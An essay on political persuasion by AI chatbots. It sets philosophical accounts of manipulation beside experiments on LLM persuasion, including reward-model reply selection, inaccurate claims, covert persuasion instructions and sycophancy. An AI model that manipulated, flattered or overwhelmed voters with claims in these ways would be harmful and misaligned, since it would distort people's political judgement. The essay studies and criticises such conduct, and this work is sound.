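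Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option, and it works because she understands her situation and reasons correctly about it. Susser and colleagues say that people feel used after coercion and "played" after manipulation. If a landlord credibly threatens to evict a voter unless she takes down her campaign poster, he coerces her. If he is bluffing and has no power to evict her, he manipulates her by deceiving her about her options.

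The boundaries between manipulation, deception and coercion are not sharp. Greenspan thinks manipulation partly resembles both of the others. She mentions a psychology class that conditioned its behaviourist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the room. If the students do this by looking interested only when he stands elsewhere, they are imposing a small penalty on him, which resembles a threat. He takes the penalty seriously only because he doesn't know they have staged it, which resembles deception. Greenspan concludes that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because one side takes more than a fair share of control over the other's choice, which she compares to price-fixing.

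A nudge changes how options appear in a way that predictably affects what people choose, without forbidding any option or much altering incentives. The usual example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. By this standard, nutrition labels aren't manipulative but the cafeteria's food placement plausibly is, although its benefits may justify it.

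Defenders of nudges often say that nudges are everywhere anyway. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded train get jostled all the time, but this doesn't entitle anyone to jostle a person deliberately towards where he wants her to stand. Similarly, a chatbot can't avoid nudging, because it has to put one argument about rent control first, but that doesn't excuse a developer who tests every order and keeps the one that produces the most "no" votes.

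### When the persuader is a machine

Most of these definitions of manipulation involve an intention. Susser and colleagues require someone who means to hide the influence, Noggle refers to an attempt, and Klenk's first version refers to an aim. Taken literally, these definitions imply that a chatbot without intentions could never manipulate anyone. It could never rationally persuade anyone either, because Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion also requires an intention. Neither the balanced summary nor the eviction scene would then count as manipulation or rational persuasion, so distinguishing them requires definitions of both terms that don't depend on intentions.

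Sometimes the intention belongs to someone who uses the chatbot as a tool. If the landlords' association tells its bot to frighten tenants, the association is the manipulator. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) accepts that accounts of manipulation based on trickery fit AI-assisted fraud, but argues that they fit badly when the influence emerges from a system's automated behaviour. For example, a developer might reward a chatbot for keeping users talking, and training might then favour alarming stories that nobody asked for.

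Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe two ways to analyse deception without settling whether language models have beliefs and intentions. One is to drop the mental terms and call any output deceptive if it is false or misleads people. This doesn't distinguish an invented statistic that appears at random from one that appears only when it is rewarded. The other is to define intent by a system's behaviour or training. Jones and Bergen reserve the term "strategic deception" for deception that depends on particular rewards or instructions.

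This suggests a simple experiment in which a researcher asks the association's bot about the rent-control measure many times, then removes the instruction to argue against the measure and repeats the questions. If the eviction scene disappears, the instruction explains it, regardless of what happens inside the model. Klenk's later work similarly replaces intention with function, so that what matters is what the system optimises for. Klenk recognises that this may count too many systems as manipulative. He has suggested that most AI systems can't grasp what it is for one thing to be a reason for another, and if so, perhaps none of those systems can choose words in order to reveal reasons. One possible answer is that a developer can make that choice by training the system to give accurate evidence that users can check.

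Other definitions, written for AI, don't mention intent. According to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a system manipulates a person if she responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the system bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. The benefit condition partly replaces intention. It is meant to pick out manipulation that the system's objective encourages and to exclude mere errors. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses a related condition, that one could reasonably expect the outcome to favour the AI, its designers or a third party over the user.

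*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) classifies an output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, want or do, works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the quality or independence of their decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on this framework but describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting around or degrading a person's capacity to reason. Applying that description literally would require finding out what the model intended to do.

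Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, explicitly argues that manipulation does not require intent, because biased data and design choices can shift users' opinions without anyone intending it. Cheong defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. Typically, the AI system is the main cause of the change, the user has not given informed consent, and the mechanisms are hard to detect. The change is often gradual and may affect very many users.

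Cheong's definition does not depend on the speaker's intent, but it still depends on what the user was aware of. It also has the same trouble with open guilt trips, which can manipulate a user who sees what is happening. And because hardly anybody is fully aware of how a conversation has affected her, even the balanced summary might count as manipulation if the order of its arguments happened to sway the voter.

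The definitions therefore call for quite different evidence.

| Definition | Does it need an intention? | What one would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Yes, to hide the influence | What the designers planned and what the user noticed |
| Noggle | Yes, an attempt | What someone was trying to do, and whether the belief or feeling suits the facts |
| Klenk | No, a function is enough | What the training or instructions select for |
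| Sunstein | Not clearly | Whether the message tricks people out of deliberating |
| Cheong | No | Whether the user changed and how aware she was |
| *Alignment of Language Agents* | No | Why the user responded and whether the system benefited |
| *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* | No | How the message works and what it is likely to do to people's decisions |

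Only the mechanism-based definition is designed to be applied to a system's conduct alone. A reviewer would need the conversation, the relevant facts about rents and evictions, and some general knowledge of how people respond to such messages, but wouldn't need to know what the model intended or what this particular voter noticed. Noggle's account works similarly if one drops the word "attempt" and asks whether a message invites a belief or feeling that the evidence doesn't support. Susser and colleagues take a step towards this approach with "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That standard still depends on hidden influence, but a reviewer would consider what people could foresee and wouldn't have to prove what happened in a particular user's mind.

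One drawback of defining manipulation without intent is that a chatbot that invents an eviction figure by accident may count as manipulative. Intent makes little difference to the voter, because the false figure distorts her decision either way, and the developer should fix it either way. Intent matters much more for blame, because a company whose model made a mistake has done something less serious than an association that ordered a scare campaign. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about what people knew and wanted.

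### What the accounts say about the eviction reply

Suppose that after similar rent caps elsewhere, landlords sold one rented flat in two hundred, and most of the tenants in those flats could stay. The chatbot describes the sale, the notice and the voter's mother among the packing boxes, but never says how likely any of this is. The voter comes away thinking this will probably happen to them.

This version counts as manipulation under most of the accounts. Her fear is far stronger than the evidence supports, which is the kind of fault Noggle describes. The reply exploits the common tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind, so it meets the mechanism-based definition. It also gives her very little to deliberate about, as Sunstein's earlier wording requires. If the system produces such scenes because they win votes, Klenk's account applies too. Susser and colleagues could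 also call it manipulation if somebody meant her not to notice that a vivid picture had replaced a probability.

These accounts lead to different conclusions when the facts change. If landlords had sold half the flats and most tenants had lost their homes, the fear invited by the same words would be roughly appropriate. The message would then no longer be manipulative on Noggle's account, but it still would be on Klenk's if the system had picked the scene only for its effect. Or suppose the risk is small, and the voter realises that the chatbot is trying to scare her but is frightened anyway. On the hidden-influence account, the chatbot has not succeeded in manipulating her. Noggle and Greenspan can still say that something went wrong, and this seems the better answer, since recognising a scare tactic doesn't always stop it from working.

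Finally, suppose that a system trained only to win votes replies, "About one flat in two hundred was sold, and here is how that could affect your mother." Only an indifference account gives a reason to call this manipulation. The reply does not seem to wrong the voter, since she has what she needs to judge the risk. But training a system on votes won is still a bad idea, because the most effective reply next time may be a manipulative one, like the packing boxes.

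The most useful standard for limiting what a chatbot may say is therefore whether a message encourages beliefs or feelings that the available evidence doesn't support. This standard respects listener autonomy by protecting voters' ability to weigh reasons for themselves, and it allows moving descriptions of real dangers. It doesn't cover every complaint, since some accurate messages may wrong a listener by what they leave out.

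How well the standard works also depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. If economists disagree about how many landlords would sell, the chatbot can describe the danger and say that its likelihood is disputed. A developer can adopt that rule for its own product without deciding who is right about rent control. But a city council that could punish appeals to "unsupported" fears would have to decide how much tenants may reasonably fear its own measure.

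## How AI systems change political opinions in experiments

In the largest experiments so far, chatbots were most persuasive when they gave people a large number of factual claims, some of them false. A developer that tries to limit manipulation by banning scare stories and the use of personal profiles could therefore leave most of its system's persuasive power in place.

In most of these experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something else or has no conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. An effect of ten points could therefore come from small changes in many people or large changes in a few.

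### What made chatbots more persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and used 19 AI models to try to persuade them on 707 issues in areas such as housing, immigration and public sector pay. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word written argument, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later.

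Larger models tended to be more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used in a model's initial training made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. But the further training that companies give models afterward could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

The researchers also trained some models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no clear difference. The other method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of Meta's freely available Llama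 models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. The smallest Llama's effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, matching that of the older GPT-4o. A landlords' association with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's help.

To compare styles of argument, the researchers gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. A basic prompt, which only told it to be as persuasive as it could, shifted opinions by 8.3 points. The most effective prompt, which told it to provide facts and evidence, shifted them by 10.6 points. Two techniques supported by earlier research did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views.

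Personalisation made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average and no more than one point in any version. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's starting opinion and her reasons for it. They also trained models on details such as age, party and ideology. In the rent-control example, a system that picks the argument about older tenants because it has a record of the voter's worries might be hardly more persuasive than one without that record.

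This evidence is incomplete. Every chatbot could respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the experiments measured only the added effect of having information about them in advance. That information was also limited compared with what a chatbot could learn about someone over months of use.

### More claims and less accuracy

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers had GPT-4o identify every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. The number of claims in a conversation is its information density. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts closely matched GPT-4o's (correlation 0.87). Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all combinations of model, training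 and prompt.

A version of GPT-4o with web search scored every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed well with the fact-checkers'. It scored 81% of the claims above 50. But most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.6 points higher | Higher, among models with the same later training |
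| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama models) | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No clear change | 4.9 points higher |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | 2.3 points higher than the basic prompt | 10 to 16 points lower than other prompts, in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| The newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 points higher | 12.5 points lower |

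The most persuasive combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. In those conversations the chatbots made about 22 claims each, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

These results don't show that the false claims did the persuading. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also didn't predict extra persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of well-supported ones. If so, a developer may be able to make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive, as the imitation training did.

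Listeners seem unable to filter out false claims. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants who received a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A voter who gets twenty claims about rent control in ten minutes therefore depends heavily on the chatbot's developer to keep false ones out.

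### Candidates in real elections

Views of presidential candidates moved less than views of policies. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study in Nature, reports that the chats raised support for the model's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point, but that figure is for vote choice, so it isn't directly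 comparable with changes in ratings on a scale.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, where chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The effects were similar, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. This is the closest of these cases to the rent-control measure, because voters probably had much firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, and many would know equally little about a local cap on rents.

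These experiments also suggested that facts help persuade people. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality, and of the 27 strategies the researchers examined, giving factual information was among the best predictors of success. The researchers instructed the models to stick to facts, and most of the models' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in what the models "know". Whatever the cause, a developer that gives every campaign's chatbot the same instructions can't assume that it is treating the campaigns' voters equally.

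### When a prompt for facts backfires

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported two experiments with 19,145 participants that cast doubt on the idea that persuasion comes mostly from facts. In the first, some people chatted with an AI that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video for the same policy, or an unrelated video. The chats raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video by 13.5.

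On the minimum wage, the chats shifted opinion by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 points for a video. The video estimate is less reliable because the video failed to display, so the researchers adapted a result from an earlier study. The chats also held people's attention for much longer than the videos did, and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from having more time to make the case.

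Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

Chen and colleagues also tested the information prompt from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, copied word for word, against a plain instruction to persuade. Overall, it gave no advantage. It reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 and GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7 in the second experiment, but the evidence for these gains is weaker than the evidence for the GPT declines. The gains are small relative to the margins of error, and Anthropic's and xAI's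 models gained less than a point in the first experiment.

An analysis of 4,790 conversations suggests a possible explanation. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant sign a petition or contact a representative, had the strongest relationship with how far people changed their minds, and GPT-5 made them unusually often when it had the plain prompt. Explicit sources and numbers had almost no relationship with persuasion, and rebutting participants directly was associated with less of it. These correlations don't establish causes, since a chatbot may suggest contacting a representative because the participant has already been persuaded.

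So telling a chatbot to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. Facts could still explain much of the persuasion, because GPT-5 may offer plenty of them without being told, and the prompt may have kept it from doing other things that helped. The studies also used different measures. Chen and colleagues had a model rate how prominent sources and numbers were, whereas the Science study counted claims, and a chatbot can make many claims without citing anything. The election experiments don't settle how much facts matter either, because Lin and colleagues tested this by forbidding some chatbots to use facts, and Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban might make a model argue worse in general.

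Contests between AI and people provide the best evidence that the number of claims matters. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. In newer contests, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen and researched the issues in advance. The researchers later coached some of the debaters and limited one group of chatbots to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Those chatbots made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

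The restriction changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so any of the three could explain the result. Coaching had also led the debaters to make about 50% more claims, but it didn't clearly make the debaters more persuasive. Even if making more claims does persuade people, nobody knows why. Each claim might persuade them a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or the number of claims might itself impress people.

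### Getting people to act

Campaigns usually want people to act, which may take different techniques from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the chats raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

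Of the eight prompts, the information prompt changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the chatbot combine every technique raised signing by 23.7 points. The techniques included stirring people's emotions, getting them to imagine regretting inaction, and moving them from small commitments to larger ones. The differences between the prompts were modest, so getting people to talk to the chatbot may matter more than which technique it uses.

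Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the chats changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but behaviour mainly among people who did. If voting works the same way, the landlords' association would want its chatbot to give undecided tenants facts and to make more stirring appeals to people who already oppose the measure. Fact-checking the chatbot would then miss much of its effect on these opponents.

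### Outside a paid conversation

In every experiment described so far, the chatbot had several minutes of a person's attention, which campaigns struggle to get. Researchers paid the participants, generally picked the subject, and told the system to persuade. Such experiments show what a chatbot can do on instruction, but much less about what happens when a voter asks an ordinary chatbot for a summary. (*DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to that question by comparing the effects of AI conversations with those of deliberative polls, in which citizens study balanced material and discuss it.) The experiments also don't separate manipulative messages from fair ones, which Google DeepMind's work on harmful manipulation tries to do.

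Researchers took most of the measurements minutes after the conversation. The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reached people five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effect of that size could still decide a close vote, but a campaign would do better to start its conversations in the last week before the vote.

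In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

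Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which was barely distinguishable from no effect. A single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason for the gap is that the hidden chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212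 in the open conversation. Many participants had given the service a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used, but this familiarity didn't compensate.

Participants who received the hidden persuasion also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to change many minds this way without users noticing.

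Their experiment could still understate what a determined company might achieve. The researchers deliberately gave the AI restrained instructions and did not train it specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But the experiment could also overstate the effect, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move.

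The small effect is reassuring about general-purpose chatbots that slip opinions into conversations about other things. It is less reassuring about voters who ask a chatbot about a rent-control measure or answer a text from a campaign's bot, because they are already talking about politics, which people in the experiment rarely did with the chatbot.

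## When true reasons can still wrong the listener

A voter who asks a chatbot about rent control will mostly get facts and arguments. Several philosophers think these can still wrong her, though many people would say they can't, since she is free to examine what she reads and reject it. The philosophers describe persuaders who never lie to or frighten anyone, yet still seem to give the listener a fair complaint.

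### Leaving out what the listener would want to know

Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna, who is firmly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her position. She accepts the facts but thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she keeps them to herself. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

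1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of something.
2. She believes that it is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of some correct information that she suspects the listener might treat as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention this information, because she worries that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

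Anna gives Bob good arguments for a conclusion she sincerely holds, but she leaves out evidence he would consider relevant. Breakey thinks this wrongs Bob, partly because he hasn't consented to it. People normally want to judge a question on all such evidence, and Anna is more convincing because she seems to be giving a frank account. She couldn't tell Bob about the omission without ruining its effect.

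She also disrespects his epistemic autonomy, which is roughly his standing to think things through and reach his own conclusions. She has decided he would reason badly and quietly substituted her judgement for his. If he would have been right about what the facts show, she will never find out. If Bob comes across the facts later, he will have no answer to them and good reason to stop trusting Anna.

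One might reply that Bob could have looked the facts up. Breakey answers that he doesn't know what he doesn't know, which was also the trouble with the incomplete lists of candidates for governor. (The charge does fail if Anna knows that Bob already has the facts.)

The philosopher Stephen John offers a more serious defence of withholding true information. He argues that it is acceptable for scientists to hide some of the messier workings of their profession, because laypeople idealise science and may stop believing well-established claims about the climate when they see how science really works. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. McKenna adds the practical objection that hiding things would feed science sceptics' main suspicion, which on John's own analysis is that scientists' claims serve the scientists' interests.

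Breakey warns that a system for suppressing falsehoods can end up suppressing evidence that is true but misleading. AI developers face the same temptation to suppress a true fact whenever it tends to lead users to a false conclusion. It is usually better for a chatbot to state the fact and explain why it proves less than it seems to.

### When a one-sided case is fair

Breakey's fifth condition exempts a lot of ordinary argument. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them. Customers expect a salesman to talk up his product, and voters expect a politician to argue for her own side. Two people openly trying to win an argument against each other don't expect help. A scientist's audience can hardly expect her to raise pseudoscientific objections. In all these cases, listeners can allow for what was left out or look for it elsewhere.

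Another excuse for leaving out evidence is lack of space, since a persuader may put her best points first and run out of time for the rest. But Breakey thinks this excuse eventually stops applying in a long discussion, and that burying evidence in the fine print counts as suppressing it. Chatbots can rarely use this excuse because they can easily add another sentence.

Sometimes it isn't clear what a listener should expect. If you need a car and your best friend sells them, you may expect frankness from a friend who is acting as a salesman, and Breakey thinks you can then be a victim of rational manipulation. A general-purpose chatbot is even further from open advocacy, because its developer presents it as a source of help on almost any subject. A voter who asks it what to make of the rent-control measure has little reason to expect a one-sided answer. If the reply lists true facts against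 the measure and doesn't hint at any others, whoever set the system up to answer that way has wronged her.

Selective use of true facts is worse when the tone is neutral. McKenna calls it manipulative when a historian claims to set out the plain facts but selects the ones that make a favourite cause look good. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes persuading from informing by the communicator's intentions and by whether the message pushes in a particular direction. By that standard, a list of accurate facts can be persuasion.

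The landlords' association may not believe its own argument, and if so, its conduct doesn't meet Breakey's second condition. But Breakey says that conduct that doesn't meet one of the five conditions can still be wrong, and insincerity seems worse than Anna's misguided concern for Bob.

### Giving her more than she can check

A system can correct an omission by saying more, but it can also overwhelm a listener with true claims. In some experiments, the most persuasive chatbots made far more claims than anyone could check during the conversation.

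Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, gives the example of someone who looks online for a healthier diet. Two camps disagree about which health markers matter, and both cite scientific studies. She can't judge which camp's evidence is stronger, so she may follow whichever one she comes across first. This could still be rational persuasion as Mitchell and Douglas define it, since their definition doesn't require that she can tell how strong the reasons are.

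Listener autonomy requires a real chance to weigh reasons, and a rapid series of twenty claims about rents, repairs and vacancies takes away much of that chance. Housing policy is complicated, and it is condescending to decide that an adult can handle only three facts. These are good reasons to let the voter ask for as much detail as she likes, but they don't justify piling up claims just because a large number of them wins votes. A conscientious adviser would begin with the few considerations that matter most and say how strong the evidence is for each.

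People blame human advocates who deliberately overwhelm others with accurate information. A lawyer who delivers thousands of pages to the other side the night before a hearing has behaved badly, even if every page is genuine. People are less critical of a canvasser who recites statistics on a doorstep, perhaps because he has only a few to recite.

### Whether persuading someone is disrespectful in itself

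The philosopher George Tsai has a more general worry about giving people reasons. In his main example, Claire has a month to choose between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. Her father, Peter, is sure that philosophy would be a mistake. That same evening, he shows her income statistics, placement data and testimonials to get her to choose law.

Tsai thinks Peter treats Claire paternalistically, even though he offers her only reasons. Galley (2026) explains in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that Tsai's argument depends on three conditions. Peter acts because he distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, he conveys that distrust to her, and he intrudes on her thinking before she has considered the reasons on her own. McKenna gives a similar example of a doctor who presses a patient to use a particular device. The doctor doesn't have the patient's condition,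 so he can say little about the device's drawbacks, but he controls which treatments the patient can get. The patient might be rational to accept the doctor's arguments and still have a complaint about the pressure.

Other philosophers have questioned what is wrong in such cases. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that giving reasons isn't always respectful, but holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. *Paternalistic persuasion*, which is about doctors, distinguishes persuading from "convincing". It calls persuasion generally paternalistic, but says that merely giving someone arguments without manipulating them is closer to convincing,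 which isn't paternalistic.

Galley responds that Peter goes wrong mainly by giving too many reasons, too soon and with too much certainty, and by refusing to listen to Claire's, rather than by giving reasons at all. If he had pointed out one article she might have missed and then listened to her answer, his behavior would be much less objectionable. Galley's response seems right, and it suggests that Tsai's worry has limited force when a voter asks a chatbot for arguments, because she has invited them. The worry applies better to a campaign's bot that texts her uninvited, or to a chatbot that brings up rent control while she is planning dinner.

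Refusing to argue can also be disrespectful. Galley imagines David, a professor who stops at a diner on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. His pregnant waitress, Rebecca, tells him she will decline all vaccines for her child because the government has falsified the science. David knows the counterarguments, but he decides she is incapable of weighing them and says nothing. In Galley's view, this is paternalistic, because David assumes he can judge Rebecca's competence better than she can. Galley thinks David should see her as someone who has made a mistake, such as relying on bad sources, and whom good reasons could correct.

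Galley's duty to argue has exceptions. David could reasonably keep quiet because Rebecca has six tables to serve, or because he doesn't know the evidence well enough. A company that keeps its chatbot out of politics to avoid offending customers doesn't insult anyone's intelligence, but one that removes arguments because it thinks ordinary voters can't cope with them makes the same mistake as David.

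Marshall describes a kind of respect that requires people to offer each other reasons, point out each other's errors and be open to learning from each other. Offering reasons alone, as in a sincere lecture, isn't enough. A bot with fixed instructions to argue for a "no" vote also falls short, because nothing the voter says can change its position. A general-purpose chatbot can at least correct itself when the voter is right.

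### Choosing the arguments that suit her

Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a politician who uses nothing but honest, evidence-based arguments in his campaign. He collects data on voters and shows each one only the arguments most likely to convince that voter. Mitchell thinks the politician still misleads voters. The argument relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners assume a speaker is giving them as much information as the conversation requires. Voters will therefore assume the arguments they see give a more or less complete picture of what the politician stands for, and they will be wrong about what he would do in office.

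Mitchell argues that brevity doesn't explain the politician's omissions, because an online campaign shows each voter many messages, often repeating the same few points. The politician could have covered his other arguments in the same space.

McKenna defends some tailoring. To persuade conservatives that climate change is a serious problem, a campaigner might present it as an opportunity for businesses to develop new technology. McKenna thinks people who change their minds in response can be fully rational, because this framing removes a block that kept them from considering the evidence. Galley is more suspicious of appeals to a listener's existing values and calls them "pandering" because they work around her supposed defects as a reasoner. But a mathematics teacher who uses football examples for a class of football fans does something similar, and few people would object as long as the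 class learns the mathematics. The defence succeeds when tailoring leads people to consider the evidence, but it fails when the speaker uses tailoring to select which evidence they see.

The argument about older tenants, which the system picks because the voter worries about her mother, shows the difference. Suppose a good study also found that rent caps keep older tenants in their homes. Her worry makes that study just as relevant, and a thoughtful friend would mention both. A system that picks whatever is most likely to produce a "no" vote will leave the study out. It uses what she has revealed about herself to control what she learns, depriving her of the information she most needs to judge well. Profiles added little to persuasion in experiments, but this is still wrong because an argument can mislead her without changing her vote.

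Human campaigners tailor their arguments all the time. A canvasser who talks about schools to parents and about buses to pensioners does nothing wrong. But people would blame her if she knew about the study, heard the voter worry about her mother, and didn't mention the study while claiming to help the voter decide.

A developer could therefore let its chatbot use a profile to decide which topics to cover, but not which side's evidence to give on those topics.

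### Agreeing with what she already thinks

When a voter says that rent caps ruin cities, an AI may agree and supply accurate facts in support. AI researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Breakey counts strengthening an existing belief as a persuasive aim, so the reply can be persuasion even if it doesn't change her mind. He also notes that rational manipulation is usually easier when people agree, because the discussion then looks cooperative. This can make groups more polarised.

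Sycophancy deprives the voter of an independent check on her opinion. If the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with the opposite view, its agreement is no evidence about rent caps, yet she will probably come away more confident. Training that rewards replies users like can produce sycophancy without anyone planning it. Breakey's condition of deliberate suppression may not hold then, but the voter is still misinformed about the strength of her case.

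One defence of going along with people is Marshall's point that ignoring the personal reasons behind their political beliefs, such as ties to family and community, can be insensitive. Another is that the voter may only want help with a task, such as formatting a leaflet. These are good reasons for a chatbot to be tactful and not to start an unwanted debate, but they don't justify telling her that the evidence supports her when she has asked whether it does.

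We don't usually blame a dinner guest for letting a remark about rent caps pass. But a minister's economic adviser who always finds evidence for what the minister already believes is failing at the job. A chatbot is in the adviser's position when a voter asks it for an assessment.

### Inviting her to take the system's word

Chatbots have more information about housing economics than most voters, who may accept a chatbot's conclusions without following its reasoning. The leadership scholar Terry Price argues that even rational persuasion can have this effect, because the persuader has already chosen the conclusion and wants the listener to accept it.

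Galley distinguishes two ways of inviting deference. In blunt deference, the speaker tells someone to believe a claim for a certain reason without expecting her to see why the reason supports it. In subtle deference, the speaker expects her to see why but gives her no chance to argue back. Galley thinks that genuine persuasion can't produce blunt deference, because the persuader is trying to get the listener to appreciate the reasons. Persuasion can still have an "authoritative air" when a speaker without the relevant expertise offers reasons but won't listen to any in return.

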